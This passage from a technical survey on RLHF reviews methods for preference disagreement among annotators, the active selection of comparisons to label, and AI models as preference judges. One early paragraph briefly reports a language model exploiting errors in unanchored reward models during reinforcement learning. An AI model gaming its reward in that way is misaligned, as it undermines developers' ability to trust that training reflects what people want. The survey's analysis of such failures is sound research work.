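The anchored models did much better on RewardBench. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, accuracy rose from 71.7% with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the anchors. But the model trained with the ordinary loss did best on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, with 59.3%. The baselines were trained without the anchor labels, so some of the RewardBench gain could come from copying a stronger model's judgements.

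Fang and colleagues trained a language model with reinforcement learning. The anchored reward models gave stable results, but the language model soon exploited errors in an unanchored mean-and-variance model and in a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. Selecting responses by a low percentile of their predicted scores also worked better than using the mean. The tenth percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below a response's mean score, so using it penalises divisive responses.

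All these improvements were measured with another reward model, UltraRM-13b. It gives each response a single score, so it can't show whether the language model served people with conflicting preferences any better. Penalising spread may only have removed responses whose reward estimates were uncertain. Where the spread reflects real conflict, the penalty favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes, and the developer decides how large the penalty should be.

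### A reward model for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate reward model for each group of annotators, so that developers can learn what each group wants and not only that people disagree. The developer chooses the number of groups and needs to know which labels came from the same person, but needs no other information about the annotators.

The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their labels, then retrains each reward model on the labels of its own annotators. It repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. The algorithm may not need many labels per person. If the two groups disagree on 30% of pairs, an annotator who contributes 25 labels, about the average for HelpSteer3-Preference, would label around seven pairs that distinguish the groups. Even if the annotator has a 20% chance of mislabeling each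 of those pairs, most of the seven labels would match the right group's preferences about 97% of the time, provided the reward models are accurate.

The language model is then trained to help whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$. At each step, the algorithm finds the group whose average score is lowest and updates the language model to raise that score. A group's size makes no difference, so 5% of annotators can have as much influence as the other 95%.

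Like averaging utilities, this rule requires comparing scores between groups, and preference labels alone don't provide a basis for that comparison. Adding five points to all of one group's scores wouldn't change how well they fit its labels, but it could change which group looks worse off. A developer can choose a common starting point, such as setting each group's average score for the original model to zero, but a one-point difference may still not mean the same thing for both groups.

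Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 60 annotators with two sets of preferences, and repeated this for three different pairs of groups. The algorithm sorted all of them correctly within four rounds. With a single reward model, accuracy on the minority's preferences fell to 42% when the majority was ten times larger. They also trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 compare it with the untrained version on 50 prompts. The table gives the win rates for the two groups in each pair:

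| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, groups equal in size | Single reward model, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The original groups were equal in size, so the middle column seems to be the fairest comparison. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage there ranges from 1 to 8 points, which is small for a test with 50 prompts. The experiment showed that better reward models led to a better language model, but only for simulated people whose preferences fell neatly into two groups. Real annotators may agree with one group about length and another about safety.

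### Personalised reward models

A personalised reward model predicts scores for an individual. Liu and colleagues distinguish such models from methods that only estimate how reliable each annotator is. Those methods multiply the gap between two responses' scores by a number $\beta$ for each person. With a gap of 1 point, an annotator with $\beta = 2$ chooses the higher-scoring response 88% of the time, and one with $\beta = 0.5$ chooses it 62% of the time. These methods suit careless annotators better than conflicting preferences because they still assign everyone the same ranking.

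One personalised model that they describe calculates the score as

$$r(v, x, y) = v^{\top}\,\Theta\,\phi(x,y)$$

where $v$ is a list of facts about the person, $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of features of the response, and the table of numbers $\Theta$ determines how much each fact changes the value of each feature. Take the question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. Someone who has said they like quick answers might give the short response a score of 2 and the long one 0. Someone who likes thorough answers might give them 0 and 1. The model would predict that the first person chooses the short response 88% of the time and that the second chooses the long one 73% of the time.

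With 20 facts about each person and 4,096 features, $\Theta$ has about 82,000 entries, far too many to estimate from a few labels per annotator. The method therefore assumes that people differ in only a few underlying ways. Assuming two reduces the number of values to estimate to about 8,000.

The developer needs the same information about users as about annotators. A new user has to provide it, compare some responses, or accept a default. The facts collected also determine which differences the model can learn. If the data include people's age but not their expertise, the model can't learn that experts prefer more technical explanations, except where expertise correlates with age.

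The evidence for personalisation is limited. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work on personalised reward models relied on simulated disagreements, whose features and frequencies the researchers had defined. In such a test, the model only has to recover a pattern that the researchers put into the data. Liu and colleagues discuss how to estimate personal scores, but not whether language models trained on those scores serve real users better.

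### Separate scores for separate criteria

When annotators agree about each criterion but the criteria conflict, a developer can collect separate labels for each one. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), annotators first judged whether each response in a pair was safe in all 14 categories of harm. They then compared the two responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each pair therefore needed four labels, two for safety and two for preference, instead of a single preference label.

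Annotators agreed somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. Some of the disagreement had evidently come from weighing the two criteria differently, but annotators still disagreed on about a third of pairs when judging each criterion separately.

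Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the safety labels. The cost model scores the more harmful response in a pair higher, and an extra term in its loss makes the score positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones. Labeling each response as safe or harmful gives zero a fixed meaning that comparisons alone can't provide.

The language model should be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit:

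$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

Here $R$ is the helpfulness score, $C$ is the cost and $d$ is a margin that the developer chooses. During training, the algorithm maximises $R - \lambda C$. It raises the weight $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is safely below, so the developer doesn't have to guess how heavily to weigh harm against helpfulness. In tests with GPT-4 as the judge, none of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 did as well on both criteria as the adjusted weight.

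Human evaluators found 53.08% of the original Alpaca-7B model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of Safe RLHF training. Elo scores based on their comparisons imply that the final model would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. This is the strongest evidence for any method in this group, because people both supplied the labels and judged the language model. However, the later rounds also used prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so separating helpfulness and harmlessness wasn't the only cause of the improvement. In a more direct comparison, training on single overall preferences improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

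A model can meet a limit on average cost while still giving some seriously harmful responses. If 95 responses have a cost of −2 and five have a cost of 20, the average is −0.9, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also criticises Safe RLHF for not guaranteeing that the trained model will meet its limit. It replaces the average limit with a requirement that the model be safe with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model is answering. Both methods still depend on a cost model that learned a single standard of harm from annotators who may disagree about what is harmful.

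Multi-objective DPO combines criteria without reinforcement learning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, give helpfulness a weight $w$ and safety a weight $1-w$. They first train a safety reward model, then train the language model on the helpfulness labels with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,\Delta h - (1-w)\,\Delta r_{\text{safe}}}{w}\right)\right]$$

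where $\Delta h$ is the gap in $h_\theta$ that ordinary DPO uses and $\Delta r_{\text{safe}}$ is the gap between the safety scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The best fit makes $\beta\,\Delta h$ equal to the weighted sum of the helpfulness and safety gaps.

Suppose instructions for opening a locked door score two points higher on helpfulness than advice to call a locksmith, but four points lower on safety. If the weight on helpfulness, $w$, is 0.8 and the weight on safety is 0.2, the combined gap is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so training favours the instructions. If a more dangerous request has the same helpfulness gap but a safety gap of ten points, the combined gap is −0.4 and training favours the cautious answer.

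A simpler method trains on both sets of labels and weights their losses by 0.8 and 0.2. In the same two cases, it would favour the instructions by about 0.9 points each time. Almost every annotator considers the cautious answer safer when the gap is four points, so their labels barely change when it grows to ten. Multi-objective DPO can take the greater danger into account if the safety model has learned it from other comparisons.

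Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 examples from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset with separate human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on long answers to factual questions. They report results at least as good as those of reinforcement learning with weighted rewards, using a third of the computing power. However, they describe their main safety comparison as synthetic, so it is better evidence about the trade-off between scores than about people's satisfaction. Each choice of weights also requires a separate language model. The developer can offer several models and let users or institutions choose, or pick the weights for everyone.

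### Training on win probabilities

Separate scores don't help when the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces scores with a preference model that takes two responses together and predicts the probability that a random person prefers one to the other. Its predictions for different pairs don't have to fit a single ranking.

The aim is a language model whose responses win at least half of the time against those of any other model:

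$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

The minimax theorem from game theory implies that such a model always exists if it can choose responses at random. The theorem applies because the two models can be treated as players in a game that one wins whenever the other loses. When both play $\pi^*$, neither can do better by changing strategy, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

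In Conitzer and colleagues' example, 23 voters prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. At the equilibrium, the language model gives A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. Each of the three responses would win exactly half of its comparisons against the model's answers. C, which wins the Borda count, is the least common answer.

In practice, algorithms approximate the equilibrium by training the language model against versions of itself. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes a method in which the average of all the successive versions comes close to the equilibrium.

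Nash learning uses ordinary preference labels and needs no information about annotators. Nobody has to choose groups or weights, and extra paraphrases of a losing answer can't change which answer wins. But the method doesn't protect minorities. If 60% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. The guarantee also depends on who supplied the comparisons and how well the preference model predicts their choices.

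### One contested refusal

One of MultiPref's prompts asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses and the other supplies ideas. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer the ideas and 40 prefer the refusal, and that the original language model gives each response half the time.

Ordinary RLHF turns this modest majority into a nearly fixed rule. The 60–40 split gives a score gap of 0.405, and with a penalty strength of 0.1, the trained model supplies the ideas 98% of the time. The other methods lead to different behaviour:

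| Method | Extra information | Who settles the conflict | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-and-variance model | Several labels per pair, with strength | The developer, after the model flags the pair | Depends on what the developer does with flagged pairs |
| Anchored model with a penalty on spread | Two quality labels per response | The developer, through the size of the penalty | Probably a less divisive answer, if the language model can produce one |
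| MaxMin-RLHF | Which labels came from the same person | The developer sets the number of groups, and the worst-off group gets priority | Ideas half of the time, if both groups' scores run from 0 to 1 |
| Personalised reward model | Facts about annotators and users | Each user's predicted preference | Ideas for some users and a refusal for others |
| Safe RLHF | Safety labels and separate comparisons | The developer defines and limits harm, and annotators apply the definition | Ideas if the cost model considers them safe, otherwise mostly refusals |
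| Multi-objective DPO | Separate labels for each criterion | Whoever chooses the weights | Ideas if helpfulness has enough weight |
| Nash learning | None | The majority | Ideas every time, without a penalty for moving away from the original model |

Refusing at random half the time is a poor compromise. A user who asked three times would have an 88% chance of getting the ideas if they were dangerous, and half of all requests would be refused needlessly if they were harmless. MaxMin-RLHF would do better with a third response that both groups find acceptable, such as ideas set in an invented country, but only if the original model sometimes writes such a response.

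Personalisation may not satisfy people who want the model to refuse, because the model would refuse only their own requests and they may object to anyone receiving the ideas. Personalisation works better for the necklace question, where one person's long answer doesn't affect anybody else.

Safe RLHF seems the most suitable method for this request, because the developer can state what counts as harmful and apply the same standard to everyone. But annotators who prefer the refusal may still label a fictional revolution harmful while the rest label it safe, and the cost model will again average their answers. The developer would have to decide whether the harm categories cover fiction and write the decision into the instructions.

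Common tests may favour compliance, whichever policy the developer chooses. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, some language models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's automatic judge always rated the response that complied higher. A model trained to refuse such requests would score lower, even if it followed its developer's policy perfectly.

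## Choosing which comparisons people should label

Several methods for representing conflict need extra labels, such as repeated judgements of one pair or separate answers for each criterion. Active learning aims to reduce the cost by letting an algorithm choose which examples are worth paying to label. The savings depend on what the developer trains with the labels. Researchers have tested most of the recent methods with labels from language models instead of people.

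### The active-learning loop

A developer who uses active learning buys labels in small batches and uses each batch to choose which comparisons to label next. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system. In each round, 30 language models each respond to the same 64 prompts. A reward model estimates the score of every response and how uncertain that estimate is. For each prompt, a selection rule picks two of the 30 responses and a judge labels the pair. The researchers then update the reward model before the next round.

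The uncertainty comes from an ensemble of 20 small networks that score the same response. The average of their scores is the estimate, and the spread measures its uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues already used the variance of an ensemble to choose comparisons in 2017, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

### What one comparison reveals

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model gives the first response a probability $p$ of winning. Fisher information measures how precisely a label can determine the score gap. It is the average square of the slope of the log-likelihood, which is $1-p$ if the annotator chooses the first response and $-p$ if they choose the second:

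$$I = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

An evenly matched pair ($p$ = 0.5) provides 0.25 units of information per label and a pair with a 90% favourite provides 0.09, so a developer would need 2.8 labels on the lopsided pair to learn as much about the gap between its two responses as one label provides on the even pair. But the lopsided pair needs far fewer labels if the developer only wants to know which response is better. About nine labels are enough to put a 90% preference two standard errors from a tie, while a 55% preference takes about 400.

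A pair can look even for two reasons. The reward model may not know which response people prefer, or it may know that they are split. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a rule that separates the two:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} H(p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the prediction of the $k$-th of $M$ plausible reward models, $\bar p$ is their average, and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer measured in bits. A label is expected to provide 0.71 bits of information if half of the reward models predict 95% and the other half 5%, but none if they all predict 50%. A cruder rule that picks the pair with an average prediction closest to 50% would treat these cases alike, and could keep selecting the necklace question long after it was clear that people disagree about it.

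### Covering many features

Reward models learn about many features of a response at once, so the developer also has to avoid asking about the same feature every time. If $z_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, the labels together provide the information matrix

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^{\top}$$

D-optimal design selects the pairs that maximize the determinant of this matrix, which shrinks the region of plausible feature weights. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and brevity, and the developer can afford ten labels on evenly matched pairs that each differ by one unit in a single feature. If all ten pairs differ in accuracy, the determinant is 2.5 × 0 = 0, because the labels give no information about brevity. If eight differ in accuracy and two in brevity, it is 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0. An even split gives the maximum, 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56.

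The formula treats the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features. It also needs the probabilities $p_i$, which the developer has to estimate from the labels collected so far.

### Ranking several responses at once

An annotator who ranks $K$ responses, as InstructGPT's annotators did, supplies $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs. The pairs aren't independent, because an annotator who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Nine responses yield 36 pairs but have only 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, while 36 independent comparisons could carry up to 36. For four responses, the maximum is 4.6 bits from six pairs.

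Ranking still saves a lot of reading. At the lengths in HelpSteer3-Preference, ranking nine responses means reading about 18,000 characters, compared with 217,000 for 36 separate comparisons. But a single mistake, such as accidentally putting the best of nine responses last, can reverse eight pairs. A ranking also can't show that someone would have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so it hides some of the inconsistency that separate comparisons would reveal.

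### How many labels are enough

Most theoretical guarantees for active learning cover the worst possible dataset. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, prove one that depends on the actual pairs. Their goal is a reward model that, with high probability, picks the right winner in every pair of a fixed collection. The number of labels depends mainly on

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\ \max_{z}\ \frac{z^{\top} H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^{\top}\theta^*)^2}$$

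where $\lambda$ is the share of labels spent on each pair, $H(\lambda)$ is the information matrix those shares produce, and $\theta^*$ contains the true feature weights. The numerator is the variance of a pair's estimated gap and the denominator is the square of its true gap. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the labels needed.

The older criteria use only the numerator. Suppose the developer estimates one pair's gap as 3 ± 2 and another's as 0.2 ± 0.5. A rule that reduces the largest uncertainty would select the first pair for labeling, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error, which gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, and selects the pair with the higher result.

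For 100 pairs that each depend on a different feature, with gaps of 1 except for a single gap of 0.1, the older rule needs about 10,000 labels because it spreads them almost evenly, while Zhao and Jun's needs about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove a lower limit on the number of labels needed by any method with the same goal. $\rho^*$ is at most 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in that limit if no true gap exceeds 3 points, and at most 19 times if gaps can be as large as 5 points.

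The guarantee assumes that every label follows one Bradley–Terry model and that the developer can ask about the same pair repeatedly. The algorithm also has to collect all the labels from its main rounds a second time, because the proof requires a final set of labels whose pairs were fixed in advance. Picking the winner takes many labels when people are almost evenly split. A gap of 0.01 takes 100 times as many labels as a gap of 0.1, although picking the wrong winner at the smaller gap would hardly affect anyone.

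Zhao and Jun tested the simpler algorithm on recorded human labels from Bai and colleagues' dataset, training only the last layer of the reward model. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the pairs it selected predicted held-out labels more accurately than those trained using random selection, D-optimal design or three other methods. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while choosing the closest pairs started slowly and caught up. The advantage was less certain when they used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses, and some margins of error included zero.

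### ActiveUltraFeedback's preference for large gaps

The two new rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* instead look for pairs in which one response is much better. DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) draws a random score for each response from within its range of uncertainty and picks the response with the highest score. It then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one response's range and the bottom of the other's.

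Melikidze and colleagues compared these rules with seven others on the 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback. They used each rule's set of pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The four tests of the DPO models covered mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general preference. The score gap in the table is the average difference between the chosen and rejected responses on the judge's five-point scale. The gains are in percentage points over the starting model.

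| Rule | Pair it selects | Score gap | Gain on four tests | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four and one of the others | 0.94 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30, after judging every one | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | A large and a small Qwen model's responses | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain outcome | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
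| DTS | Two responses that may be the best | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its closest rival | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | Probable best and probable worst | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest possible gap | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better DPO models than 60,000 randomly selected pairs. This result is the basis for the claim of comparable results from one-sixth of the data. The gains are by far the largest on the general preference test, but without that test DRTS still averages 8.3 points, compared with 3.6 for random selection.

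The saving is much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset. The final advantage over random selection is also doubtful. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gains on RewardBench 2 were 27.7 points for DRTS, 28.2 for DeltaUCB and 27.8 for random selection. The repeats may not have used the settings tuned for reward models, so they don't disprove the advantage.

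The labels for these pairs all came from Qwen 3 235B, a large language model, rather than from people. The model scored each response for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions, and the response with the higher average won. In a separate check, its preferences matched people's 62.7% of the time. It scored responses without random sampling, so it would normally give the same scores again, whereas people are often inconsistent.

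The label count also excludes the large collection of preference pairs used to train *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the existing reward model that supplied the ensemble's features. A developer working in a specialist field may have no such model, and would probably need more labels before the rules could reliably find large gaps.

### Close pairs or clear ones

Uncertainty rules favour close pairs, but people are least consistent about slight preferences. This inconsistency makes close pairs less informative, though not necessarily less informative than clear ones. With a flip rate of ε, an evenly matched pair provides (1 − 2ε)² × 0.25 units of information. At a flip rate of 20%, it provides 0.09 units, the same as an error-free label on a pair with a 90% favourite. But people make mistakes on clear pairs too. If the flip rate is 29% on the evenly matched pair and 15% on the pair with the 90% favourite,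 as the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests, the first provides 0.044 units and the second 0.023. Those rates may exaggerate the problem, because they include some hesitation that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for.

Human inconsistency alone is a weak reason to avoid close pairs when training a reward model. InfoMax's results fit this, since it did about as well as random selection on RewardBench 2. But InfoMax did badly with DPO, which trains the language model directly on each pair. A pair of excellent answers may teach the model to avoid something good, while a pair with a large gap in quality shows it what to write and what to avoid. Melikidze and colleagues similarly argue that large gaps give a clearer signal.

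*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports the opposite for DPO, where selecting difficult pairs worked better than selecting pairs by their margin. It selected from datasets that already had labels, so its method reduces training time but not annotation costs. Its pairs also came from existing collections, while Melikidze and colleagues could choose among 30 models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. In their tests, using only the 15 largest models made the results substantially worse, but five large and five small models did nearly as well as all 30. Large gaps seem to help most when the candidates include some very poor responses.

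If large gaps between responses are best, the developer may not need to ask people. DeltaQwen uses no labels, only the assumption that a 32-billion-parameter model's response is better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, and it had the highest average gain with DPO. People's judgements add most where nobody can predict them, such as on whether to refuse a borderline request. A rule that always selects pairs with an obvious winner will rarely select those cases.

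### Buying labels while the model trains

Online methods collect labels on responses from the current version of the language model, so the data stay on-policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a fixed dataset wastes expensive feedback because it can't adapt to what the model still needs to learn.

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, updating it and its reward model after every 64 comparisons, and used an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They also project that a million labels would match a billion, a thousandfold saving, but this extrapolates the results of ordinary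 RLHF from 200,000 labels to a billion.

Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The ordinary method collected all its comparisons on responses from the starting model, while the new one updated the model continually and added a small positive number to every training signal, which kept performance from collapsing. All the labels came from a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It picked between responses at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry formula, so its labels for close pairs were inconsistent, as people's are. But its labels reflected a single set of preferences and included no misreadings, and the same simulator judged the final models.

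Human annotators would struggle to keep up with this schedule. Buying 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds, which would take six years with a vendor that delivers weekly. A six-week contract would allow only about six updates. A developer could use much larger batches, but the later questions in each batch would be chosen using an outdated reward model.

Online methods can also need many labels when some responses are far better than others. If two responses' scores differ by 10 points, the better one almost always wins, and a label provides about 1/5,500 as much information about the gap as a label on an evenly matched pair. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) argues that earlier online methods work well only when the range of rewards is small. It proposes basing exploration on the probability of winning instead of the reward,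 and proves that the number of labels then grows much more slowly with that range.

### When random selection is good enough

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO. Their rule first picked the prompts on which the language model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. They tested it on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using several reward models and versions of GPT-5 as judges. The rule did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round of selecting and training took about 20 times as long.

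The exception was Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness. With one judge, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, while active selection left it unchanged. The random runs varied enormously, so a few had evidently collapsed. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may make fragile training more stable without making it more efficient.

Their rule favoured large gaps, as DRTS does, but the results may have differed because all their candidates came from the model in training. Its responses to one prompt were probably similar in quality, so choosing the widest gap among them may achieve little. Noise can also cancel out the benefit of selection. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes selecting pairs by their effect on the language model's parameters, predicts that all selection methods will perform alike on very noisy data.

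The extra computing needed to select pairs matters much less when people supply the labels than when an AI judge does. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating 30 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and selecting the pairs takes about 105 GPU hours, while generating two responses to each of 60,000 prompts takes about 40. The extra 65 hours would save 50,000 human labels, worth $156,000 at the worked budget's lower rate. The AI judge would need only about 33 GPU hours to produce those labels, so selection would use more computing than it saved.

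The number of labels can be a misleading measure of cost, because some pairs take longer to judge. ActiveDPO had to correct its selection rule for a bias towards long responses, which take annotators longer to read. The same study found that data selected with one language model's help were less suitable for training another, so a developer who switches models may have to buy new labels sooner.

Active selection changes how often each pair appears. When majority preferences form a cycle, that change alone can decide which response wins. It also makes the labels unsuitable for estimating how often annotators disagree in general. Developers who use active selection should therefore have annotators label some randomly chosen pairs as well.

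### Choosing the annotator too

A label's value also depends on who gives it. If an annotator's reliability $\beta$ multiplies the score gap, the information in one label becomes $\beta^2 p(1-p)$. On an even pair, an annotator with $\beta = 2$ provides 16 times as much information as one with $\beta = 0.5$. When the gap is 1 point, the ratio falls to about 7. It therefore makes sense to send the closest pairs to the most reliable annotators, as long as they don't charge proportionally more.

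*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), which covers labelling in general, describes two ways to match annotators to questions. The developer can choose a question first and then rank the annotators for it, or choose both together, for example by multiplying the question's expected value by the annotator's expected performance. For preference data, Zhao and Jun cite earlier work by Liu, Shi and Sun that extended D-optimal design to account for annotators' expertise.

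These methods suit questions with a right answer, such as which algorithm solves a problem in number theory. When people want different things, a developer who measures reliability by agreement with others will send most questions to people who share the majority's view. For subjective tasks, *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) suggests that the selection rule should determine whether to ask a language model or a person, and which person to ask, including someone who represents a minority. For example, if the question is whether a college chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, another label from a well-off student would add little, but a label from a student who depends on aid could reveal a need that the reward model does not account for.

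## Using AI models to label preferences

A language model can compare two responses quickly and cheaply, in seconds. Developers use AI labels to extend human data, to check it and often to replace it. These labels remove some kinds of inconsistency, since a model doesn't get tired or click the wrong button. But a model with a bias will repeat it across millions of labels, and a model that always picks one side of a real disagreement removes that disagreement from the data.

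### How a model produces a label

The model that labels preferences is usually called the judge. The developer gives it a prompt, two responses and one or more principles for choosing between them, such as "choose the more accurate response, and don't reward length for its own sake". The judge then either writes a verdict, often after reasoning about both responses, or answers with a single letter, A or B. If it answers with a letter, the developer can use the probabilities it assigns to A and B as a graded label.

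The order of the responses can change the result, so developers usually run each comparison twice, swapping the responses the second time. For the question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, a judge might give the short answer a probability of 70% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The short answer averages 55%, while the first position averages 65%, so position affected the verdict more than the responses did. A judge that always picked the first response would give 100% and 0%, which average to 50%, correctly showing that its verdicts contain no information about the responses.

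The developer can discard such a pair, call it a tie or train on the 55%. With a graded label $q$ and a score gap $\Delta$, the reward model's loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is lowest at a gap of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, or 0.20 when $q$ is 0.55. The 55% describes the model's uncertainty. It doesn't mean that 55% of people would prefer the short answer.

*TaP* collected responses to each prompt from 65 language models. Comparing every pair would have taken 2,080 comparisons per prompt, so the researchers sorted the responses into five clusters and kept one from each, which left ten pairs. A judge model scored both responses in a pair for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then scored them again in the opposite order. The response with the higher average won. The researchers compared pairs because judges that scored one response at a time often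 gave similar responses identical scores. All four criteria had equal weight, so a response could make up for an error by being clearer and more complete, which may be acceptable for general advice but not for a question about medication.

### Three early systems

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach on a large scale. The developers wrote a short list of principles and had a model choose the less harmful of two responses according to a principle from the list. They trained a reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness. AI labels therefore replaced human labels only for harmlessness, where the developers could state what they wanted and annotators would otherwise have had to read a lot of unpleasant material.

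Google researchers compared the two kinds of labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. For summaries, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to a model trained on neither kind 71% of the time, and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time. In direct comparisons, they had no overall preference between the two trained models. On harmlessness, 88% of responses from the model trained on AI labels were harmless, against 76% from the model trained on human labels. Because people judged the responses, these results are stronger evidence than most later comparisons, though summaries of Reddit posts are easy to judge.

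*UltraFeedback* (Cui and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public dataset of AI preference labels. GPT-4 rated four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers have since trained many open models on these ratings, which all come from a single model.

### What an AI label costs

The RLAIF researchers estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost about 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. They assumed GPT-4's prices at the time, two model runs per pair, and a human rate of 11 cents per 50 words for 304 words of text. The human figure looks realistic for such short texts, since it comes to about $32 an hour for someone reading 240 words a minute.

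Both the human and AI costs in this comparison have changed. In the worked budget, one five-minute human judgement costs $3.13, because recent conversations are much longer. For AI labels, suppose a leading model costs $5 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $25 per million written. Reading 2,000 tokens and writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning, once for each order of the two responses, would cost 7 cents in total. The same job would have cost 24 cents at GPT-4's 2023 prices. An open model can be far cheaper. Melikidze and colleagues' figures imply about 33 GPU hours for 50,000 labels, or a fifth of a cent per label at an assumed $3 per GPU hour.

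On these assumptions, a human label costs 45 times as much as one from a leading model and about 1,600 times as much as one from the open model. The ratio is only ten to one in a sample budget in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which assumes 50 cents for a human label and 5 cents for a label from language models guided by human examples. The old claim that AI labels are ten times cheaper is therefore still about right for short texts and elaborate AI procedures, but it greatly understates the difference for long texts and a single open model.

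### Dividing the labels between people and models

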